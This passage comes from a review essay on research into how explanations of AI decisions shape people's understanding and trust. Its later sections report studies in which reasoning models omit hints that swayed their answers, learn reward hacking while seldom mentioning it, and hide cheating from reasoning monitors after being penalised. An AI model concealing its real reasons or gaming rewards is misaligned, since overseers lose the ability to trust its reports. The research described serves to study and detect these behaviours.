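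The evidence that ranges work better than single values is also weak. Ordinary counterfactuals and SHAP scores didn't significantly beat having no explanation, but the three types of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another. The extra reliance was probably useful, since people tended to make larger errors when they used their own estimates. But the researchers didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so they can't tell whether people shown ranges would have relied just as heavily on a less accurate AI.

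They also didn't test whether people noticed what the intervals leave out. A range for each factor shows how far one statement about one house extends, but not which factor mattered most. Seven of the nine interviewees thought they could tell that from an ordinary counterfactual.

### What the condition about limits requires

Gilpin and colleagues require that people be able to understand where a simplified explanation falls short. This could mean that people will notice the limits by themselves or that they can learn them with help. Few of the explanations in these experiments meet the first standard. People missed most of the limits even when the explanation was true, the model was simple and a note described what the explanation showed. An organisation therefore can't assume it has met the requirement just because its explanations are accurate.

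The results are more encouraging on the second reading. With the full chatbot, people recognised more than 60% of the questions that their explanation couldn't answer. This counts against the view that people without training can't learn the limits at all, so an organisation can't excuse a misleading explanation by saying that nothing would have helped. But a printed warning would probably fall well short. Even with a chatbot that explained the relevant limit in reply to their own questions, people recognised only about half of the unanswerable questions for SHAP and a third for ICE.

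In the earlier study, Xuan and colleagues had already doubted that a warning would be enough, because any explanation leaves out too much to list. A long list would also leave readers to work out which items mattered to them. The chatbot avoids this by mentioning a limit only when it is relevant to someone's question, so it depends on people asking.

These experiments also concern the kind of limit that is easier to warn people about. No ICE curve measures importance, so a researcher can write that warning once. Each surrogate gets different cases wrong, so someone has to find those cases before anyone can be warned. Sullivan's conditions for a legitimate idealization could help an analyst check whether an explanation keeps the factors that matter, but applicants may still not know the explanation's limits.

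It may be best to answer a rejected applicant's question directly, so that she needs no warning. If she wants to know whether a higher income would have helped, the lender can tell her that it would have rejected her at any income because of her district. She can understand that without knowing what a SHAP score measures. A lender that can't anticipate people's questions could test its notice on a sample of applicants before sending it out. *Explanation Navigator* recommends that such tests include questions the explanation can't answer, with "cannot tell" as an option. If most of the sample gave the same unfounded answer, the lender would know which misreading to correct.

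## Whether trust rises when understanding does not

People who don't notice what an explanation leaves out may trust a system more without understanding it any better. In an extreme example, the bail experiment, Lakkaraju and Bastani calculated that a deliberately false explanation made law students 9.8 times as likely to trust a biased model. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern with explanations that contain no information, explanations that are true but irrelevant, and ordinary charts.

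### Empty explanations

An empty explanation teaches people nothing, so if trust rises after one, better understanding can't be the cause. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone at a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

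| Let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues think that people often grant a favour out of habit when the request comes with a reason, without attending to what the reason is. When the favour is larger, people listen to the reason, and an empty one no longer makes them more likely to agree.

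The groups were small. For the small favour, 14 of 15 people complied when given an empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 given none. Later work also suggests that people pay more attention to reasons than this result implies. In the first of four studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason given. The original experiment also measured compliance, not trust. A rejected loan applicant has much more at stake than someone waiting to copy a few pages, so if the result carries over to loans at all, it predicts that an empty explanation would have little effect on her.

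*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a meal-planning app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used her age, weight and height to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and they saw a level of certainty for each recommendation.

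| Out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations raised trust and perceived understanding about as much as real ones. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so no participant could have understood how it chose the meals.

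Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small. Their empty explanations also contained some information. One promised that the mother would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The promise matters even though the reason is worthless, because she was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results too much. The four people who chose salad after reading empty explanations all said that they wanted the best result for her. The promise may therefore account for some of the difference from the group with no explanations, but not for the similarity between the other two groups, since both read it.

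The study's most useful suggestion is to compare explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether an explanation's content raised trust or whether any text would have. This uncertainty applies to the gains in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, which came from adding AI-written explanations to charts.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to judge such things as whether a patient had a high risk of stroke or whether it would rain the next day. After answering, each person saw a prediction from a system that chose at random and was right half the time. Some people also saw an explanation, for example that 86% of people with similar values for the listed factors had a low risk of stroke. The percentage was real, but the system hadn't used it to make its prediction.

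People who saw explanations had 2.7 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating (95% interval 1.4 to 5.3). They were also more likely to change their answer to match the system's when they had disagreed with it (odds ratio 2.2, interval 1.0 to 4.6). Changing an answer could be reasonable, because a true statistic about similar patients is evidence about this patient, however the system reached its prediction. But the software that wrote the explanations included the percentage of similar cases supporting the prediction only when it was at least 60%. Otherwise, it listed factors that would supposedly have changed the result.

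### True but irrelevant detail

Extra facts can hide the reason for a decision as effectively as empty phrases can. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether candidates will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Its predictions are correct for 93.7% of candidates because nearly all candidates pass. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be correct for 94.8%.

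Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates with the model's predictions in front of them. Everyone saw the candidate's profile and read that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group also saw the model's accuracy figures. Another saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with others, and the records of three similar candidates. Everything on the screen was true, but nothing revealed that the model used only race and gender. The records showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

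| | Profile and prediction | Accuracy figures added | Charts and similar candidates added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Trust in the model (total score) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 25.3 |
| Agreed that it was fair across races (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

People who saw the most detail agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others. They were also more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong, and they were more satisfied with the explanation.

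Participants given more detail didn't understand the model any better. When Correll and colleagues asked participants to comment on the model in their own words, only three people, one in each group, identified part of what it used, and nobody identified all of it. The extra detail may even have made the main problem harder to see. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, and 8 said something important was missing. Both kinds of comment were less common in the other groups. One participant called the model fair because it had "no racial or gender bias".

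With fewer than 30 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain. Trust ratings differed significantly only between the groups given the least and the most detail, and ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. Comments are also a weaker measure of comprehension than a test, since someone may suspect that a model uses race without writing it down. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because an accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to anyone who doesn't know how many candidates pass. Including the pass rate would have helped participants judge that figure.

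Simplicity did not reassure people in this experiment, since the model fits in one sentence and even the shortest display was more complicated than that. The imaginary lender could also reassure an applicant without simplifying. A letter with a dozen true facts about her finances would look more thorough than one that mentioned only her income, but it could still leave out the district. Gilpin and colleagues want companies to offer fuller descriptions of their systems, but these help only if the added material includes what the model used.

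Even details that could expose a mistake may make people more willing to accept it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants with the help of a system that scored each applicant's suitability. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how factors such as grades and English skills had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted heavily against her, although her CV showed that it was above average.

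People with charts kept their own ratings closer to the wrong scores than people without them did, even though they could have caught the error by comparing the chart with the CV. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. People with charts also rated their understanding of the system higher, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 2.58. Hunsicker and colleagues didn't test whether they understood it better, but any improvement didn't help them correct the scores. People trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, but the charts seem to have made them more hesitant to depart from those scores.

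### When understanding lowers trust

Kaufman and colleagues studied a biased loan model, comparing participants' trust with their scores on a comprehension test. They ran eleven surveys with 818 people in total. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and in one set of test cases it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw explanations of seven decisions. One of the seven scenarios compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different answers. Participants took the test, rated their trust, and said whether the model seemed fair and whether it used factors it shouldn't.

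Six of the surveys, with 438 people, each used a different existing display. Three of the displays were the LIME and SHAP charts. The other three were ELI5, a coloured table of scores for each factor; Anchors, which gives a rule that is enough to determine the model's answer; and ceteris paribus profiles, which are curves like the ICE curves in the credit card interviews.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
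|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force chart | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays with the lowest comprehension scores had the highest trust. Individuals who understood the model better also tended to trust it less (r = −0.28, p < 0.001), but the relationship was modest, accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. The curves scored low partly because the test asked which factor mattered most, which they aren't designed to show. Because every group saw an explanation, these surveys can't show whether any display raised trust above what people would have felt with no explanation.

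People who understood a model better trusted it less because they noticed more bias in how it treated men and women. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. Once the analysis accounted for perceived bias, the remaining link between comprehension and trust was slightly positive and not significant (0.05, p = 0.49).

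People's ratings of their own understanding were only weakly related to their test scores, so those ratings would have been a poor way to identify those who had missed the bias.

Correlations like these can't show what caused what. Someone who is suspicious from the start might study the charts harder and also trust the model less. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three follow-up experiments. In the first, they added printed values to the curves, so that people could read the size and direction of each factor's effect. In the second, they kept a clear display but replaced the model with a fairer one, which recommended loans at similar rates for men and women and for older and younger people. In the third, they kept the biased model and compared a busier display, with extra curves for each factor, with a plainer one that had no axes. The effects are in standard deviations:

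| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding printed values | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Using a fairer model | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using the busier display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

Of the three experiments, the third comes closest to what critics of explanations fear. The model was equally unfair in both versions and people understood it almost equally well, but those with the busier display saw less bias and trusted the model more. The effect was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation. In the bar exam experiment, more detail also went with more trust and fewer complaints about bias.

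Better understanding lowered trust in Kaufman and colleagues' surveys because there was a fault to find. Their summary, that people who understand a model more trust it less, would be wrong as a general law. The second experiment shows that people trust a fairer model more when they can see how it works. It doesn't show whether understanding a fair model better would raise trust, because the researchers never varied the clarity of the display for that model.

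People also have to recognise the fault when they see it. Most people know that a lender shouldn't treat women worse than men, and some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its list of factors included sex and age. A model that discriminated through postcodes might not alarm someone who understood every chart.

Participants' interests seem to have mattered more than the design of the display. They trusted the model much more when they thought it would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one (a difference of 1.26 standard deviations). A lender that surveyed only successful applicants could therefore find high trust regardless of how it explained its decisions.

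### When explanations fail to reassure

Other experiments found no rise in trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to pick out offensive tweets, first alone and then with a classifier's help, and had usable answers from 286 of them. One classifier was right about 97% of tweets and another about 76%. The third was right about only 3%, because the researchers had trained it on reversed labels. Some participants saw the four words in each tweet that had influenced the classifier most. Others saw words highlighted at random, or no highlights. They then rated their trust on a five-point scale:

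| Classifier's accuracy | Real highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Explanations did not raise stated trust in any classifier, including the worst. Both kinds of highlight lowered trust in the most accurate classifier (97%), and random highlights significantly lowered trust in the middle one. Accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. Even the least trusted version of the 97% classifier was trusted more than any version of the worst.

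Perceived understanding and trust did not move in opposite directions. For the most accurate classifier, both were highest without highlights. But people's sense of understanding was a poor guide to what they could have known. They rated the worst classifier as less predictable than the best, although it always gave the opposite answer to the best one, so anyone who noticed this could have predicted both equally well.

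This is good evidence that explanations can't make people trust a system whose failures are obvious. Participants had labelled the same 15 tweets shortly before, so they could compare the classifier's answers with their own, and the worst classifier contradicted them almost every time. The experiment is weaker evidence about trust in a system that is usually right but makes mistakes people can't see.

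Papenmeier and colleagues also measured how often people gave up a correct label for the classifier's wrong one. With the most accurate classifier, the rate was 0.36 for real highlights, 0.17 for random ones and 0.06 for none. The version without highlights, which people said they trusted most, misled them least. This classifier made so few mistakes that most people had about one chance to follow it into error. If the groups were equal in size, roughly eleven people were misled with real highlights and two with none. The researchers call their results on this measure ambiguous, but the difference between real highlights and none was significant and in the same direction as in the hiring experiment. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that explanations raise stated trust, but not against the claim that they increase overreliance.

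*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested whether faulty explanations make people trust a model less. In an online experiment, 1,058 people guessed the ages of faces in photographs, and most of them saw a neural network's guess. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the picture that had supposedly influenced that guess. The real maps concentrated on the eyes and on lines in the face. A second set came from a different network, which had learned to use the background as a clue. The third set highlighted random patches around the edge of the picture. All three sets accompanied the same network's guesses, so only the explanations differed.

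Adding any of the maps to the network's guess didn't significantly change how close people's answers were to that guess. Chu and colleagues call this closeness trust, although it measures reliance more directly than confidence. The maps didn't improve accuracy either. People were wrong by an average of 10.0 years without help, 8.4 with the network's guess, and between 8.0 and 8.7 when they also saw maps.

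The faulty maps therefore neither reassured people nor warned them. People rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7, and the real ones 5.37, for how easy they were to understand and how reasonable they seemed. Some people did notice a problem, including one who wrote that the AI had done badly at recognising the face but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct", judging the network by its answers and ignoring the explanation.

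The maps had no statistically significant effect, which makes a very large effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. The confidence intervals allow for real maps having brought people's answers up to 1.1 years closer to the network's guess, and for random maps having pushed them up to 1.5 years further away. Those changes would equal 30% to 40% of the usual gap.

Two other experiments found that poor explanations can reduce trust or reliance. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but baseless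 explanations, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. With the stroke and weather predictions, by contrast, baseless explanations made people more likely to agree.

### What may separate the cases

The different results may depend on whether people can see the model's errors. This is an inference from comparing the experiments, which also differed in their tasks, explanations and measures of trust. People who can check the answers can use them to judge how good the system is, so an explanation does little to reassure them. When people can't check, they may take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign of quality.

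| Experiment | Could people see the fault? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Papenmeier and colleagues, worst classifier | Easily, by comparing its answers with their own | Explanations made no difference to trust |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes, if the display was clear | Trust fell as people noticed the bias |
| Correll and colleagues | Hardly, from eight predictions | Trust rose with irrelevant detail |
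| Sadeghi and colleagues | Hardly, since the cases were difficult to judge | Trust and agreement rose |
| Chu and colleagues | Only if a guess was far out | No significant change in reliance |

The law students fit this pattern too, since they saw an explanation with acceptable factors and could not spot the hidden ones. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) also fits, because it found that explanations reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

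Sadeghi and colleagues had already proposed a similar account of the mixed findings, based on how easily people can assess the task. They cite the age-guessing study as an easy case. That seems wrong, because people who are off by ten years on average can't reliably tell when a network is off by eight. But if explanations raised reliance whenever people couldn't check the answer, the real heat maps should have clearly raised it, and they didn't.

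An explanation may also have to look relevant to raise trust. Random words in a tweet or patches of wall behind a face are visibly poor reasons for a prediction, while a candidate's grades are an obvious input for an exam model. This could explain why random highlights lowered trust in the middle classifier, but not why the real heat maps, which highlighted sensible parts of the face, had no clear effect. People may have found them uninformative, or the effect may have been too small for the study to detect.

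The Eurovision result is harder to explain this way. People presumably couldn't check whether a song had won, and the explanations were plausible, yet they made people less likely to agree. This may be because people have firm opinions about songs and few about a stranger's risk of stroke. In the stroke and weather experiment, people who were confident in their first answer seldom changed it, with or without an explanation. But explanations didn't make them less likely to agree, so confidence can't fully explain the Eurovision result.

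Participants in the hiring experiment had the CVs and could have found the errors, but the charts still drew them towards the wrong scores. Being able to check may not help unless people do it. The people labelling tweets had formed their own opinions beforehand, whereas those judging applicants saw the system's score before giving their rating.

If the inference is right, rejected loan applicants are among the easiest people to mislead with a reassuring explanation. An applicant knows her own finances, so she could notice a wrong figure in the lender's letter, but she could not tell that the model also uses her district.

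Researchers could test the inference by repeating the bar exam experiment and telling half the participants each candidate's real result after each judgment. If seeing errors matters, extra detail should raise trust less in that half. The model predicts that every Black man will fail, although only a fraction did, so even a few results could reveal the error.

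## Explanations written by language models

The explanations in most of these experiments were charts, rules or sentences from a template. A language model can instead write a fluent paragraph about any decision and adapt it to the reader. This could help people who misread charts, but it could also hide gaps better than a chart does. Prose links facts with words such as "because" and "so", and readers may assume the system behind the decision made the same links.

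How much a language model's explanation can reveal depends on the information the model had. A chatbot may be explaining its own answer or describing a chart of another system's decision. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read this text as an explanation too.

### When a model explains its own answer

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what a chatbot writes when someone asks "why?" is just more output:

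1. A language model writes by predicting what text comes next, a word or part of a word at a time.
2. When someone asks it to explain an answer, it runs again and predicts text that suits the new request.
3. A real explanation of the answer would draw on what produced it, such as the training data, the parameters or the network's internal activity.
4. If the model can't consult those facts while it writes, its explanation can't report them.

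Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but Sarkar thinks it leaves the explanation just as ungrounded. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they are outside the process they seem to describe. They may be correct, but they deserve no more belief than the answer. He contrasts them with LIME and SHAP explanations, which analysts calculate from the model.

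He overstates this contrast, since researchers have made LIME and SHAP leave out a model's most important factor. But an analyst who uses LIME has to run the model, whereas a language model can explain its output without checking anything.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, so checking the sum could not have revealed that the explanation didn't match the computation.

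Sarkar's argument is weakest at the "if" in step 4. When a chatbot explains an answer in the same conversation, the network can draw on the internal calculations it made while reading and writing the earlier text. It therefore has access to some of the relevant information, and experiments can test whether it uses it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models as they ran, then asked whether they noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests some access, but the model usually failed at a task much easier than giving the reasons for a decision.

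The evidence Sarkar surveys is also mixed. He cites one study in which a model's account of which words mattered did about as well as LIME, and several in which models misrepresented the reasons for their predictions. The claim that models can't reliably explain themselves would be easier to defend than the stronger claim in his title.

He also says that people often don't need to know how the model works. Someone who asks an AI for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does and whether it is right. A language model can explain the formula without any insight into itself, and the user can test the explanation on a few cells. Fok and Weld want explanations to allow this kind of check, but it doesn't help a loan applicant rejected by a language model, because she wants the actual reason for the decision rather than an argument that someone *could* give for it.

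### What happens when people believe it

Sarkar's main example of harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and could be found in legal databases. Strictly, this reply was a second false claim and not an explanation of the first, but the lawyer made the mistake Sarkar warns about by treating the model's statement about its output as better evidence than the output.

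Sarkar says that presenting such text as an explanation to people who expect a real one is a "dark pattern", a design that tricks users. He proposes that the chatbot give a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer to help the user evaluate it, but he didn't test this. In the credit card experiment with chatbots, people who had been told an explanation's limits still missed many of them, so the disclaimer alone would probably do little. The arguments against the answer might help more, because people can check them.

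In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how much a false explanation can change people's beliefs. In their preregistered experiment, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation. Both groups received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback.

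The researchers produced the reasons with GPT-3, an early language model, by having it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for the same headlines. It could complete both, so its ability to give a reason was no evidence that a headline was true or false.

| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
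| Further effect of adding a reason | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The reasons thus made wrong labels considerably more harmful. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't preregistered this comparison, and it may not mean that false reasons are more convincing. If people's first ratings are mostly right, deceptive explanations can change them further. For example, if someone first rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise her rating by only 1 point, but a deceptive one can lower it by 3. The comparison between labels with and without reasons doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

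People paid some attention to content. Some of the deceptive reasons wouldn't have supported their conclusion even if true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less with these flawed reasons than with valid ones, which roughly cancels the extra effect of giving a reason. The flaw made no significant difference for true headlines. Empty explanations had raised trust in a meal-planning app almost as much as real ones, but people seem harder to satisfy when a reason has to support a surprising claim.

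People who scored well on a test of careful thinking weren't significantly less affected, and those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false reason (p = 0.02). The researchers had selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so GPT-3's ordinary mistakes might be less persuasive, although later models write much better prose.

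Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers then had the models write explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

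The same study found that explanations can also help people judge a model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which roughly indicates how likely that answer is to be right. When the researchers matched the wording to this probability, so that doubtful answers came with an admission of doubt, people's estimates became more realistic and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from adding information about the model that the default explanations had left out. This required access to the model's probabilities, so a chatbot that merely writes "I am sure" does not help people in the same way.

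### When a language model explains another system

A language model describing another model has an advantage over one describing itself, because an analyst can give it material to work from. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested such descriptions using charts made with LIME, SHAP and other common methods for seven uses of AI, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each of the 128 participants went through all seven twice, once with the charts alone and once with a text beside each chart, in random order. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the texts from images of the charts and some background on each system.

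After each chart, participants rated their agreement with "I understand how the model works" and said how far they trusted the model's prediction.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Chart alone | Chart with generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The estimated gains were 0.35 points for understanding and 0.26 for trust (both p < 0.001). Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, the gains were 0.43 and 0.30.

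The study didn't test comprehension. Participants didn't have to predict an output, name the factors the model used or find an error. The results therefore don't show whether the texts gave people understanding or only the feeling of it, as in the illusion of explanatory depth. The paper acknowledges this and recommends comprehension checks and error-detection tasks before anyone relies on such texts in high-stakes settings.

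The study's further analysis doesn't settle whether people trusted the predictions more because they understood them better, which would be good news. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounts for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. But each person gave both ratings at the same moment, and a text that merely sounded competent could have raised both.

The texts also gave people reasons for trust unrelated to understanding. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original studies, so the text for the circuit boards reported that inspectors who used the heat maps caught 93% of defects, compared with 82% without them. That is a sensible reason to trust the system, and a reader could accept it without looking at the heat map. Perceived understanding also rose most for the circuit boards, by 0.53 points.

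Participants may not have read the texts closely. The circuit-board text is nearly 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text than on pages without one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Or the texts may have saved them time on the charts. The gains were largest among people who seldom used explanation tools. They had the most to learn, but they were probably also the least able to notice when a text described its chart incorrectly.

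The chart may misrepresent the model, and the language model may add a second error when it describes the chart. This could easily happen with the imaginary lender. For the applicant in the district who earns 40,000, SHAP gave income a small positive score and the district a large negative one. A language model that saw only these scores might write that her income counted in her favour but wasn't enough to outweigh her district. Although that seems to fit the chart, it suggests that a higher income *could* outweigh the district, when the lender would reject her whatever she earned. Some people in the credit card interviews misread SHAP scores in this way on their own, and a fluent explanation can lead readers to the same mistake.

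A well-designed text can instead make the limits of an explanation clear. The text for the circuit boards explains that the heat map shows where the model found something unusual, but not why the fault occurred or what kind it is. The credit card chatbot also taught people what they couldn't learn from their charts. Its language model had little room to invent anything because it worked from facts that people and separate software had supplied.

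Researchers could find out what the texts in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* taught people by repeating the study with a test that includes questions the charts can't answer. A third group could read texts of the same length that contain no information about the model. If this group's ratings rose as much, the content of the explanations would account for little of the increase.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

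Reasoning models write out their working, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sarkar's argument applies less directly here because the model uses this text as input when it writes the answer, so the text can affect the result. But much of the network's computation never appears in the text. The chain of thought is therefore still a simplified explanation, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer.

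In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or a claim that someone had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

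Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, which a supervisor would most want to know about, the figures were 41% and 19%.

The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. People in Steyvers and colleagues' study took length as a sign of accuracy. A reader who similarly took it as a sign of openness would have put more trust in the reasoning that left out the hint.

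The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could score well by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

These rates come from situations that the researchers designed to produce omissions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions without planting hints, using pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Some models tended to answer "yes" to both, with a different argument each time, so at least one argument must have been a rationalization of a bias towards "yes". This happened on 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but on only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

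The same Claude model did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other, but the tests measured different things. Chen and colleagues considered only cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted contradictions across all their questions, and a model can omit its real reason without contradicting itself. Neither figure shows how often the reasoning behind an ordinary answer is incomplete.

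### How training can make the reasoning less honest

A model rewarded for good results during training may learn to get the reward by a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The run wasn't part of any model that Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

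Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning that refer to hacking | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who relied on what the model said would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. If the signs of hacking are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

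Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this compares only two small runs. OpenAI researchers had already produced a similar effect on purpose. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025), they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

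Herman feared that a whole field would drift towards persuasive explanations, and training here produced that drift in a single model. The penalty favoured reasoning that looked acceptable, which the model could produce either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. A company that trained its models to write reasoning that customers found reassuring would run the same risk, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone.

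### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Even at the end of Google's faulty run, the reasoning mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks. Text that leaves out a lot can still be the best warning available. In an experiment without the penalty, Baker and colleagues used a second language model to detect two common ways of cheating on coding tasks. It caught 95% of cases when it had access to the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it had access only to that model's actions.

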